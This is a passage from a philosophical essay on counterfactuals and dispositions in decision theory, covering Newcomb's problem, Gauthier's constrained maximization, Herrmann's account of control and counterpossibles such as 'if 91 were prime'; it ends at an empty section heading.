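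Wolfgang Schwarz had already raised a difficulty for proposals of this kind in a 2014 blog post, which Williamson and Sandgren quote. If we can't combine an act's consequences, it is unclear how to calculate its value, because an outcome is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. In Gallow's semantics, an agent who cares about both the laws and the initial conditions may know what would happen to each but have no complete outcome to evaluate.

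Suzie's original bet is a hard test for this semantics. Gallow decides whether one variable influences another by looking at worlds that differ slightly from ours, which may either contain small miracles or have slightly different pasts. Both kinds of world give the same answer for the simpler bets, but they disagree about this one. P has the same truth value in all the nearby worlds with late miracles, whatever Suzie does, so her hand doesn't influence P and she should raise it. In nearby worlds without miracles, P is true whenever she lowers her hand and false whenever she raises it. By Gallow's test, her hand then influences the distant past, and she should lower it. So Gallow seems to face the choice between miracles and backtracking again here, after avoiding it in the simpler cases.

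### What does a disposition add?

Suzie's arm works and nobody is holding it down, so she is disposed to raise it if she decides to. Determinism doesn't remove this disposition, just as it doesn't stop an untouched lamp from being disposed to light. It doesn't mask the disposition either, since nothing would block her arm if she decided to raise it. If P is true, the past leads her to decide on something else. A dispositionalist can therefore say that she has a general ability to raise her hand even if she was always going to lower it.

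This supports the view that Suzie faces a real decision, but it doesn't show what she should do. Philosophers who base abilities on dispositions would probably say that Simone may be able to bet even though the past determines that she won't. Sandgren and Williamson accept this, but they deny that it is therefore rational for her to act in the hope of an outcome that would break a law.

The ability belongs to a small system, Suzie and her immediate surroundings. The world as a whole may lack the corresponding disposition. If P is true, the total state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, was not disposed to lead to her raising her hand. Billy is disposed to pay her $10 if she raises it and P is true, but under the laws of nature, no total state of the world could trigger that disposition. Someone who considers only Billy's disposition makes the same kind of mistake as the lamp's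 owner who ignores the breaker.

The obvious remedy is to consider the whole world and follow manifestation chains from that Christmas Day onwards. In every chain where Suzie raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, while in every chain where she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. This identifies the right choice without miracles, but it is backtracking, because it compares chains with different pasts. In a Newcomb problem where the past determines both the choice and a correct forecast, the same method leads to taking one box.

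A dispositionalist who wants to take both boxes can start the chains at the moment of choice and include the actual past in the first stage. The forecast then stays the same whatever the agent does. But P also stays the same, so Suzie should raise her hand. If P is true, the first stage combines her raised hand with a past that had no power to produce it. The chain contains no miracle only because it starts after the point where Lewis would have put one.

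Dispositionalists who think the laws are metaphysically necessary must reject Lewis's small miracles, because on their view things with our powers couldn't have broken our laws. L would then have been true whatever the scientist wrote, which gives the right answer in the law bet. But under determinism, the past would have been different if the scientist had acted differently, unless the closest worlds are impossible ones. So these dispositionalists face the same problem as Dorr and Goodman when the scientist has to endorse or deny H.

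Dispositions therefore only move the dilemma to the choice of system and of the moment when the chains start. That still helps with most decisions. The powers of the switch, the wiring and the breaker can make it true that the lamp would have lit, and the first stage needn't include how the owner came to press the switch. Suzie can't leave out the past, because Billy's payment depends on it. She has to decide whether the chains can legitimately start from a stage that includes both P and her raised hand, and the powers of actual things don't settle that.

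## What should be held fixed when a predictor responds to an agent's disposition?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can't see the agent's future choice, so a reliable forecast has to rest on something that already exists when the predictor makes it. An obvious candidate is the agent's disposition. Suppose that yesterday the agent was disposed either to take only the opaque box or to take both, and the predictor examined this disposition to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Today the same disposition leads to the agent's act. The disposition is then a common cause of the forecast and the act, and neither of them causes the other.

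### Acting differently and being different

Suppose that agents always act as they are disposed to, and that the predictor misreads one disposition in a hundred. The opaque box is then 99 per cent likely to be full for someone disposed to take it alone, and 1 per cent likely for someone disposed to take both. The table gives the expected payoff for each combination of disposition and act, including the two in which the agent would act against their disposition.

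| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Disposed to take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If we ask what would happen if the agent acted against her disposition, we compare the two figures within the same row, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better. If we instead ask what would have happened if she had been disposed otherwise, we compare $990,000 with $11,000, and the disposition to take one box is $979,000 better.

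Dispositions can make both answers true. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds the million. If she had taken both, she would have had $1,001,000, because the money was already there and nothing was disposed to remove it. If she had been disposed to take both, she would very probably have had only $1,000, because the predictor was disposed to leave the box empty for people with that disposition. The manifestation chains for the first counterfactual begin today, when she reaches for both boxes, while those for the second begin yesterday, with a different disposition. Because the antecedents differ, the two counterfactuals don't conflict, and an agent can accept both without knowing which should guide her choice.

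The second antecedent is possible. In a discussion of functional decision theory, Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is an ordinary contingent claim. Causal decision theorists agree that such suppositions matter before the forecast. If a pill could make an agent who would otherwise take both boxes disposed to take one, CDT would recommend paying up to $979,000 for it before the forecast. Causal decision theorists disagree with one-boxers only about what she should do after it.

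The figures depend on where the predictor's errors come from. Suppose instead that the predictor identifies every disposition correctly, but agents act out of character 1 per cent of the time. The disposition to take one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010, and the disposition to take both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. The predictions still match what agents do 99 per cent of the time, but now only agents who are disposed to take one box and instead take both get $1,001,000.

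It also matters whether the predictor reads the disposition of the agent alone or of the agent together with the boxes. Suppose the agent is disposed to take one box, but seeing the $1,000 would instantly remove that disposition, as a fink does. A predictor who examined only the agent would fill the box, and the agent would take both boxes. A predictor who simulated the whole encounter would foresee this and leave the box empty. That predictor responds to the disposition of the larger system, just as someone who wants to know whether the lamp would light has to consider its breaker.

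### Drescher's street

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who defends one-boxing, thinks an agent can sensibly act for the sake of things that her act doesn't cause. In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he describes choice as a computation that selects an action according to what would be the case if the agent took it. In one of his examples, P is the proposition that the state of the universe a billion years ago determined that he would now raise his right hand, much like the proposition in Suzie's bets. If he wants P to have been true, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change the past, but he claims to have as much choice about P as about raising his hand. He treats the contents of the opaque box the same way.

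Drescher recognizes that reasoning from an act back to its origins can go badly wrong. In chapter 5 of his book *Good and Real*, he discusses someone deciding whether to cross a busy street. Suppose she is a careful person who never steps out in front of traffic, and a lorry is approaching. She might reason that she would cross only if it were safe, so if she crossed now, it would be safe. Her premise is true, but acting on the conclusion could kill her. She has held her carefulness fixed and changed the traffic it responds to. If she instead holds the approaching lorry fixed and supposes that she is careless, she correctly concludes that crossing would be dangerous.

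Drescher can't distinguish this case from one-boxing by saying that she can see the lorry but not what is in the opaque box, because he also recommends taking one box when both are transparent. In that version, the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars in the larger box, and puts the money there only if she would then leave the $1,000. Drescher holds that an agent who sees the million should still take only that box, because if she were to take both, the million would not have been there. He admits that this is shockingly counter-intuitive.

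A better explanation is that the two cases differ in what depends on the disposition. The money in the transparent box depends on how the agent is disposed to act when she sees a million dollars, but the lorry's approach doesn't depend on how the pedestrian is disposed to act when she sees a lorry. So if we change the disposition and follow events forward, the box becomes empty but the lorry keeps coming. This rule agrees with Drescher about both cases, but he doesn't offer it in the talk. He says there that a convincing argument would need a theory of "would be if" that he hasn't presented. A two-boxer will still object that the agent evaluates taking both boxes by imagining an empty box when she can see that it is full, just as the pedestrian imagines an empty street when she can see a lorry.

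### Acts out of character

Even without a predictor, it is hard to say what to imagine when an agent considers acting out of character. Schwarz is a two-boxer and generally happy with CDT, but in the blog post *Why would you do that?* he worries about how to make the theory precise. Suppose you will choose B because you have every reason to. If you chose A instead, would your beliefs and desires have been different, or would a glitch in your brain have made you act against them?

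Suppose first that an agent's dispositions would have been different if the agent had acted differently. You are afraid of heights, so you decide not to walk to the edge of a cliff. The view would be worth 5 to someone without the fear and −10 to you, and staying away is worth 0. If you had gone, you presumably wouldn't have been afraid, so going seems to be worth 5. According to the theory, you should then go, even though you would be terrified.

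Schwarz's other example is Professor Procrastinate, who declines a request to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If he had accepted, perhaps he would have had a stronger sense of duty and finished it. By this reasoning he should accept, even though he has no such sense of duty. A more general problem is that if people always had motives that made sense of their choices, you would be maximizing expected utility whatever you chose, and could never choose badly.

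If your actual motives are held fixed instead, you find yourself walking towards the cliff for no good reason. You would probably turn round at once, feel disturbed and see a doctor. People who wonder whether to go to the edge don't have this in mind. Schwarz considers assigning some chance to each case, but thinks that this only combines the two sets of errors.

Gallow replied in the comments with a puzzle he had learned from the philosopher Ned Hall. "If I had worn a pink shirt today, Bob wouldn't have noticed" can be true if Bob pays little attention to clothes. But Bob would certainly notice if a small miracle turned the shirt pink in front of him. Gallow suggests that we evaluate such conditionals while holding fixed background assumptions, such as that shirts don't change colour. For decisions, he would assume that your beliefs and desires don't suddenly change, and that you act for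 reasons that continue to motivate you until the act is complete, even if they aren't your strongest reasons. You would then walk to the edge, afraid, without turning round. Gallow similarly argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some alleged problems for CDT are really problems for theories of what to suppose.

Schwarz was still uneasy, because you may have no reason to go to the cliff. He asked whether you wouldn't then notice that you were making a bizarre mistake. If you didn't, you would have to be deluded about your own desires or unable to reflect on them. He also warned that an assumption that suits ordinary conversation may be wrong for decisions. For example, the natural reading of the sentence about the shirt is backtracking: it supposes that you put on a different shirt in the morning.

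The same difficulty affects both comparisons in the Newcomb table. The $991,000 figure assumes that an agent disposed to take one box could take both at no extra cost. If acting against her disposition would send her to a doctor who charged $1,500, she would do worse by taking both, for a reason unconnected with the predictor. Comparing dispositions has the opposite fault, because someone disposed to walk to the cliff edge probably wouldn't have your fear. We could stipulate that only the disposition to make this one choice differs. Professor Procrastinate would then accept the review and fail to write it, which is the right result. But a terrified person who is disposed to walk to the edge for no reason is as odd as one who does it through a glitch.

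### Gauthier and Fisher on good dispositions

Some philosophers think we should primarily assess the agent's disposition. David Gauthier developed this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as part of an argument that it is rational to be moral. He contrasts a straightforward maximizer, who always chooses the act with the best expected result, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people who seem disposed to cooperate in return.

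The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the constraint can be worth. In Drescher's version, two players each get $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $100. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers, the rest are straightforward maximizers, and people can read one another's dispositions imperfectly. Two constrained players recognize each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward player fools a constrained one into cooperating 20 per cent of the time, and otherwise both defect.

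| | Meeting a constrained player | Meeting a straightforward player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 0.8 × $99 + 0.2 × $1 = $79.40 | 0.8 × $1 = $0.80 | $40.10 |
| Straightforward maximizer | 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $1 = $20.80 | $1 | $10.90 |

The constrained maximizer doesn't gain by making better choices in each encounter. She gains because other people give her better opportunities. (Drescher defends cooperation on different grounds. He argues that if two players are both solving the same problem correctly, each can expect the other to reach the same answer. He admits that this assumes perfectly rational players who know that the other is rational too.)

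Gauthier considers a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as she would get with any other disposition. He holds that acts expressing a rational disposition are also rational. In Newcomb's problem, this view favours taking one box.

Critics reject the last step. The LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues that a reward for having a disposition doesn't make the later act reasonable. It discusses Rachel, who takes both boxes and envies Irene, who took one. The post quotes a defender of one-boxing who says that Rachel envies Irene "her choice, and only her choice", and then that Rachel wishes for a disposition to choose differently. Wishing for Irene's choice is different from wishing for her disposition. In the dispositional version of the problem, the predictor rewarded Irene's disposition, and her act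 only cost her $1,000.

In Derek Parfit's more violent example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational because the robber then has nothing to gain by carrying out his threats. But while the drug lasts, the man begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and it is hard to call that rational just because it comes from a useful state of mind.

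Gauthier could reply that the drug destroys the man's ability to reason, whereas a constrained maximizer understands what she is doing and why. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that her understanding gives her a reason to leave the $1,000. She knows why it was good to be disposed to leave it, but she also knows that the prediction has already been made.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher finds important problems in Gauthier's formulation and develops his own. He concedes that intuitions give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT, but argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. This is a promising approach, though which theory does better may depend on the purpose. A teacher who praises rational conduct to form lasting habits has reason to assess dispositions, while someone advising a friend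 already standing in front of the boxes has more reason to assess acts.

Fisher's theory also has a problem with timing. It relies on a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the agent visits the predictor. But a predictor might base the forecast on the state of the world before the agent was born. She had no dispositions then, so none of her later dispositions can affect the forecast. We could assess her parents' disposition to have a child who takes one box, but then we would be assessing her parents rather than her.

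### What is an agent choosing between?

Some of the trouble with acts out of character may come from describing the options badly. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) starts with what an agent can do. A hiker's turn at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever she wants. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says the agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about.

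An agent disposed to take one box can also take both, because she would decide to if she had other beliefs or desires. This change in motivation shows that the option is available, but it doesn't mean she should imagine having those beliefs and desires when she works out what taking both is worth. Schwarz says the counterfactuals in his definition should probably exclude backtracking.

An option's description can also cover circumstances the agent can't choose. Suppose you will get a reward worth 10 if you close your eyes unintentionally, and a penalty of 10 if you close them intentionally. You can't choose to close them unintentionally, so you keep them open. But if you had closed them, you would probably have done so unintentionally. If the probability of that is 0.9, "closing my eyes" has a utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The theory then recommends closing them, although anyone who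 followed the recommendation would be closing them intentionally and would get the penalty.

"Deciding to close my eyes" avoids this problem, but Schwarz doesn't think such descriptions work in general. A skilled marksman chooses between thousands of finely different aims without having a separate description for each. People can also be unsure what they have decided. Schwarz takes his solution from robotics. Each command a robot sends to its motors has a label in the robot's probability function, and the label doesn't describe any movement. The robot learns that one label goes with moving left 80 per cent of the time, and might lower this to 50 per cent if the floor is likely to be slippery. Schwarz proposes that human decisions are internal control states with similar labels, and that an agent who chooses becomes certain only of the label. He sets aside cases where the agent lacks full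 control over her decisions, such as one where a demon strikes her down as soon as she starts deciding to turn left.

In Newcomb's problem, the labels for taking one box and taking both don't mention the agent's character or the forecast. She still has to decide how probable a full box is if she supposes each label. If she treats the label as evidence, the probability is 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both. If she supposes it as CDT requires, the probability is the same for both. Schwarz's account is compatible with both evidential decision theory and CDT, so it clarifies what the agent supposes but doesn't settle what she should hold fixed. Similarly, the label for walking to the cliff doesn't settle whether she would be afraid when she got there.

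### Control for an agent who is part of nature

In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, Herrmann (2023) tries to explain control without asking what would happen if the agent did something she is certain not to do. He requires a model of an agent who sees herself as part of nature to contain all her reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and to leave out anything she considers impossible. She does just one thing in any single possible world, so Herrmann looks for control in the pattern of her uncertainty about which world is actual.

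His example is Hyperion, the sun titan in a poem by Keats. Hyperion would rather fight the young god Apollo, unless Apollo's sister Artemis is going to join in. He asks the prophetess Phoebe whether Artemis will join, and she may tell him or ignore the question. If Hyperion fully controls whether he fights, he is certain not to fight if he learns that Artemis will join, and certain to fight if he learns nothing.

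Herrmann's strong test generalizes this. An agent takes herself to have complete control over a set of alternatives only if, for each one, she might learn something that would make it the most desirable, and learning this would make its probability 1. A weaker test covers someone who can only try. For an alternative A and a fact E that makes A the more desirable of two alternatives, it requires

P(A | she learns E) > P(A | E)

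The left side has to be greater because E might make A more probable even if she never learned about E, and the test is meant to detect the effect of her learning about it.

Herrmann describes what looks very like a disposition, with learning as its stimulus and an act as its manifestation. But he attributes control to the agent's uncertainty, whereas a dispositionalist attributes it to the agent. They disagree about someone who is certain that she will take one box. Herrmann holds that she no longer has a decision to make, but a dispositionalist can say that she is still able to take both boxes, whatever she believes about herself.

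Herrmann's test separates Drescher's street from Newcomb's problem, at least for some agents. If the pedestrian learned that a clear street would be worth more to her than she had thought, the street wouldn't be more likely to be clear. In Newcomb's problem, suppose there is a very small chance that a collector has offered the agent $2 million if the opaque box turns out to be empty. She may or may not hear about a genuine offer before she chooses, and the predictor takes into account what she will hear. If she follows EDT, she will take both boxes if she hears of an offer, and the opaque box is then 99 per cent likely to be empty. Otherwise she will take only the opaque box, which is then 99 per cent likely to be full. The likely contents of the box change with what she wants, so she passes the weaker test for them.

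An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whatever she hears, because that is always worth $1,000 more. Her box is 99 per cent likely to be empty either way, so she fails the test. Whether an agent seems to control the box therefore depends on which decision theory she already follows. Herrmann leaves open whether passing his test is sufficient for control, and a two-boxer can cite the first agent as evidence that it isn't.

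## Can a disposition make a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true?

An agent disposed to take one box could have been disposed to take both, so we can consider a possible situation when we ask what she would then have won. But some counterfactuals have antecedents that couldn't be true. Suppose a computer tests whether numbers are prime and displays "prime" or "composite". The number 91 is 7 × 13, so it couldn't have been prime. Yet people who trust the computer will say that if 91 were prime, the computer would display "prime", and they will deny that it would display "composite".

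A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. The antecedent has to be impossible in itself, not just incompatible with what we know. We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless forever, so "if thinking had never occurred" doesn't introduce a counterpossible.

### Why the standard semantics makes them all true

Lewis's first clause and Stalnaker's absurd world both make every counterpossible true. So on both theories, if 91 were prime, the computer would display "prime", and it would also display "composite".

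This may look like an arbitrary convention, but Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, derives it from modest assumptions. (He is not the Williamson who writes with Sandgren.) The argument has four steps:

1. The truth value of A □→ B depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those worlds also make B true.
2. If A is impossible, there are no worlds of either kind, whatever B is. So all counterpossibles have the same truth value.
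3. A □→ A is always true, even when A is impossible.
4. So all counterpossibles are true.

Someone who wants some of them to be false will usually reject the first step, by bringing in more than possible worlds.

### Hobbes and the sick children

*Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997) gives the best-known example of a counterpossible that seems to have a definite truth value. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. If he had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would not have cared. That sounds true, and "they would have cared" sounds false.

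Nolan's more general reason is that people often have to reason about impossible theories. Set theorists disagree about the axiom of foundation, which excludes sets that contain themselves. If mathematical truths are necessary, one side believes something impossible. Still, each side can work out what would follow if the other were right. If the axiom were false, there would be sets of the kind it excludes, but 1 would still not equal 2.

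To allow for this, Nolan adds impossible worlds to Lewis's ranking, with at least one for every proposition that cannot be true. A counterpossible is true if its consequent holds at the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. A world where Hobbes squares the circle and little else changes is closer to ours than one where he does so and every other proposition is true as well. Nolan also tentatively suggests that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. In that case, counterfactuals with possible antecedents keep the truth values they have on Lewis's account.

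Impossible worlds are easy to accept if worlds are sets of sentences, since some sets contain sentences that can't all be true. They are much harder to accept on Lewis's view that worlds are concrete universes, because a universe with a round square would contain something that really was both round and square.

The larger problem is for logic. If the only two truths were that there is a red rose and that there is a red apple, then there would be a red rose, and there would be a red apple. But it would not be true that some flower had the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third truth. Nolan accepts that we can't always combine consequents to draw a further conclusion, though he thinks the inference is safe when the impossibility is minor.

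### Williamson's defence of the standard result

Williamson first replies that a vacuously true sentence can still be informative. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on the standard view, since the theorem is a necessary truth. This doesn't give anyone a shortcut to proving the theorem, because a mathematician has to know that a sentence is true to rely on it in a proof.

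His strongest evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, every prime would divide p!, so none would divide p! + 1, and p! + 1 would be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite. The proof needs both counterfactuals, although they have the same antecedent and opposite consequents. On a theory like Nolan's, the closest impossible world where p is the largest prime might be one where p! + 1 is composite but not prime, which would make the first counterfactual false.

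A defender of impossible worlds can say that mathematicians speak in a context where logic and arithmetic stay fixed. Williamson objects that reaching a contradiction should then push listeners into a different context, where the mathematician's argument fails, yet the argument remains compelling. His objection is good for consequences that a mathematician would actually derive. It is less persuasive for the children, because nobody would conclude from Hobbes's geometry that they would be interested, except by the rule that a contradiction implies everything.

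Williamson attributes the judgment about the children to a mental shortcut. To judge "if A, B", people suppose A and reject the conditional if they reject B on that supposition. This usually works, but it can fail when A is impossible, because further reasoning from A might have led to B as well. For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false because consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3. If 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would also be a multiple of 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290.

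We make a similar mistake about "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". It sounds false, but it is true because there are no dolphins in Oxford, and so none that lack arms and legs. Logicians have learned to overrule that reaction, and Williamson recommends doing the same with counterpossibles. His explanation shows that a counterpossible's seeming false doesn't settle whether it is false, but the shortcut would produce the same impression if it were false.

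### Heidi's proof and the computer's display

Dispositions might settle whether a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, without appeal to possible or impossible worlds. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan argue that ordinary things have dispositions with impossible stimuli. Vetter discusses several of their examples. Jane is disposed to be surprised if there is a round square in front of her. Heidi, a mathematician, is disposed to prove a certain conjecture if there is a proof of it. The conjecture is false, though nobody has yet refuted it. Computers seem to have similar dispositions to report a mathematical result if it holds.

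Vetter thinks a dispositionalist can explain away Jane's case, because Jane may be disposed to be surprised only if she believes there is a round square in front of her. Heidi's case is harder. Nobody can prove something false, so believing the conjecture would not enable her to prove it. The computer's stimulus also seems to be the mathematical fact itself.

If the computer is disposed to display "prime" if 91 is prime, and is not disposed to display "composite" if 91 is prime, then its dispositions would make the first counterpossible true and the second false, just as a sound breaker makes the difference for the lamp. But Vetter finds that dispositionalists can't accept this without giving up their view that a thing is possible just when something has a disposition for it. Heidi's disposition would manifest in a proof of a false conjecture, so such a proof would count as possible.

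The computer example can also involve an impossible manifestation. Displaying "prime" is possible, but a computer could also print a proof of each result it reports. If it is disposed to do this for 91 if 91 is prime, the manifestation includes a proof that 91 is prime, which is impossible.

Someone who believes in impossible worlds can define the possible as what is true in some possible world, and use a further criterion to separate possible worlds from impossible ones. A dispositionalist can't define the possible as what manifests some possible disposition, because dispositions are supposed to explain what possibility is.

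Without impossible dispositions, however, each account gives all counterpossibles the same truth value. COUNT requires every relevant system to have a disposition with the antecedent as its stimulus, so it makes them all false. COUNT* applies only to systems that have such a disposition, and none do, so it makes them all true. In the table, the computer is the only relevant system.

| If 91 were prime, the computer would display… | With impossible dispositions | Without them, under COUNT | Without them, under COUNT* |
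|---|---|---|---|
| "prime" | True | False | True |
| "composite" | False | False | True |

Vetter leaves the choice between COUNT and COUNT* open, but COUNT has the obvious drawback of making even "if 91 were prime, 91 would be prime" false, along with both counterfactuals in the proof about the largest prime. COUNT* gives the same results as Williamson's view, as do the schemas C1 and C2 if no manifestation chain contains anything impossible.

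In *A Plenitude of Powers*, Vetter (2018) defends a mathematical disposition, the power for 2 + 2 to be 4, which she uses to answer Yates. But a power for 2 + 2 to be 5 would refute her account of possibility.

### An astronomer, a planet and a key

Vetter also argues that there are no impossible dispositions. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for the planet Venus, so it is impossible for Hesperus not to be Phosphorus. Hari, an excellent astronomer, studies the planets and has no interest in logic. If Heidi has her disposition, then Hari is surely disposed to make a great discovery if Hesperus is not Phosphorus. But he doesn't seem disposed to make a great discovery if Phosphorus is not Phosphorus, since that would be a discovery for logicians.

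The two descriptions of Hari differ only in which name they use for the same planet. So if there were impossible dispositions, what a thing was disposed to do could depend on what people called other things. Vetter thinks this can't be right. If a key is disposed to open a door named Dora, and the door is also named Doris, the key is disposed to open Doris. Philosophers call a context referentially opaque if swapping two names for the same thing within it can change a sentence's truth value. Vetter concludes that there are no impossible dispositions, because they would create opacity and dispositions never do.

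Some ordinary dispositions seem to be counterexamples. Reinhold, a skilled mountaineer, knows Mount Everest by that name but not by its Nepali name, Sagarmatha. He may seem disposed to climb Everest if he tries, but not to climb Sagarmatha if he tries. Vetter answers that trying to climb one is trying to climb the other. Reinhold would respond differently to the thoughts "I shall climb Everest" and "I shall climb Sagarmatha", but those thoughts are different stimuli.

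An opponent could keep only the impossible dispositions that we can describe without names, such as Jane's. Vetter calls this ad hoc, because the intuitions that support Jane's disposition support Hari's equally well. Another option is to insist that Hari has both dispositions, since they have the same stimulus under two descriptions. That avoids opacity, but it means rejecting an intuition about Hari much like the one that supported Heidi's disposition.

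Vetter gave the more direct answer in *Potentiality* that potentialities have no stimuli, and therefore no impossible stimuli. The argument about Hari is meant for philosophers who think dispositions do have stimuli.

### Reading counterpossibles as claims about evidence

Vetter still has to explain why one claim about the computer sounds true and the other false, so she distinguishes two readings of "would". On a circumstantial reading, a counterfactual is about how things in the world would develop. On an epistemic reading, it is about what someone's evidence supports.

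Vetter borrows an example of the second, epistemic reading from Edgington. The organizer of a treasure hunt says that the treasure is in the attic or the garden. One player sends her partner to the garden, searches the attic, and finds the treasure there. She later says, "If it hadn't been in the attic, it would have been in the garden." She may be right even if the organizer never thought of using the garden, because she is reporting what she could infer from the hint. Such uses aren't rare. Vetter cites a survey of recorded English that classified 64.3 per cent of hypothetical uses of "would" as epistemic and 22.9 per cent as circumstantial.

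Whether an epistemic claim is true can depend on which names it uses. Suppose a criminal called Ortcutt also uses the name Lingens, but the police aren't sure of this. A detective can truly say "Ortcutt might not be Lingens", but not "Ortcutt might not be Ortcutt". Vetter argues that counterpossibles with varying truth values are sensitive to names in the same way, and that circumstantial claims never are, since they are about things rather than our names for them. She concludes that these counterpossibles are epistemic. A theory of dispositions doesn't have to cover them, and something like Nolan's semantics may be right for them.

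The computer is a good test of this proposal. Before anyone enters 91, a user knows that the computer is reliable but hasn't tried to factorize 91. If she assumes that 91 is prime, her evidence supports the conclusion that the computer will display "prime". An engineer has traced the program and knows that it will divide 91 by 7, find no remainder, and display "composite". If she assumes that 91 is prime, she has to doubt either the trace or the computer's reliability. If she trusts the trace, she will conclude that the computer would display "composite".

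So the same sentence can be true relative to the user's evidence and false relative to the engineer's, without any change in the computer. Epistemic claims normally vary with evidence in this way, but it means that the computer itself doesn't make the counterpossible true.

Even so, the computer's possible dispositions are part of the explanation. Compare it with a broken computer that displays "composite" for every number. Both display "composite" for 91, but only of the first does it sound true that it would display "prime" if 91 were prime. They differ in how they respond to other numbers. The working computer is disposed to display "prime" when someone enters 89, for example, and the broken one isn't. This gives the user a reason to trust the first computer and not the second, so Vetter can explain the difference without an impossible disposition. (Functional decision theory, which ranks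 acts by what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm returned them, may need more than a claim about evidence.)

### If gravity had been different

Dispositionalists face counterpossibles outside mathematics too. Suppose mass is by its nature a power to attract other masses with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Then nothing with mass could have obeyed a different law. Yet it seems plainly true that the planets would have followed very different orbits if gravity had obeyed an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. Handfield, in *Counterlegals and Necessary Laws*, calls such sentences counterlegals and tries to explain why they don't seem vacuous.

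Handfield starts from an example about water. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that water is necessarily H₂O. We can consider a world where the liquid in the rivers and lakes is another substance, XYZ, in two ways. If we consider it as a way things could have been but are not, then water would still have been H₂O, and the rivers would have contained something else. If we consider it as a way our own world might turn out to be, then water is XYZ. Handfield calls a claim conceptually possible if it holds in some world considered in this second way.

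Dispositionalism could also turn out to be false, since nobody can establish it by reflection alone. Handfield suggests that people who talk about different laws presuppose that the laws could have been different. He makes the presupposition explicit: if it turns out that mass could have obeyed an inverse cube law, then the orbits would have been very different if it had.

To evaluate the expanded version of the counterlegal, we first consider as actual a world where the laws could have been different. Handfield's best candidate is a Humean world, where laws are only regularities. We then look for the worlds closest to that one where gravity obeys an inverse cube law and ask how the planets move. The original counterlegal is still vacuous, strictly speaking, but the expanded version is not vacuous and is probably true.

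On this account, dispositionalists make sense of an ordinary remark about gravity by considering what would be true if dispositionalism were false. This is coherent, but it means that the actual powers of mass don't make the remark true. Handfield's method also needs worlds with different laws, so, as Kimpton-Nye argues in *Necessary Laws and the Problem of Counterlegals* (2019), it can't help those who think that all possible worlds have the same laws. He suggests treating counterlegals as claims about a fiction, since fictions can describe impossible things. Dispositionalists who deny that there could have been alien powers may need this alternative. *Laws of Nature* (Kimpton-Nye 2021) instead develops a theory of powers on which the laws are necessary in one sense and could have been different in another.

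### A steak on a Monday

Necessary laws also cause trouble for counterfactuals that don't mention laws. Handfield imagines saying on a Monday, "If I had a steak in the fridge, I would cook it tonight." He buys steak only on Tuesdays and would have eaten last week's by now. If the laws are deterministic and necessary, a steak in the fridge today would require a different past all the way back to the origin of the universe. Perhaps no lawful history contains both the steak and his being hungry tonight. The counterfactual would then be vacuously true, and so would "If I had a steak in the fridge, I would throw it away."

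Handfield again makes a presupposition explicit, this time that a steak could have been there without a vastly different past. One way this could be true is if properties can appear spontaneously. A neuron could then fire without a cause and send him to the butcher. This uncaused firing would play the same role as Lewis's small miracle.

But Handfield must exclude rival worlds, such as one where the nitrogen in his fridge has a special power to produce gristle in exactly the conditions found there. If that universe were perfectly symmetrical, a steak would also appear in the fridge of his mirror image. It would then be true that if Handfield had a steak, his double would have one too, which seems wrong. To rule this out, he proposes a new ranking of worlds. The first priority is to limit how many kinds of thing differ from actuality, the second is to preserve an approximate match of particular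 facts, and the third is to make the differences uniform. Perfect match, which Lewis considered so important, counts for little or nothing.

Handfield presents this ranking as a sketch, and he allows that someone might take such contortions as evidence against dispositionalism. But a dispositionalist who uses manifestation chains can avoid them in the steak case. The first stage of a chain can contain a steak, a fridge and a hungry person without including how the steak got there. Such a stage is possible, since many actual fridges contain steaks, and the powers in it can lead to dinner. The counterfactual about the inverse cube law has no such first stage, because its antecedent changes the powers themselves.

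## What would make it true that a program's different output would have led to a different result?

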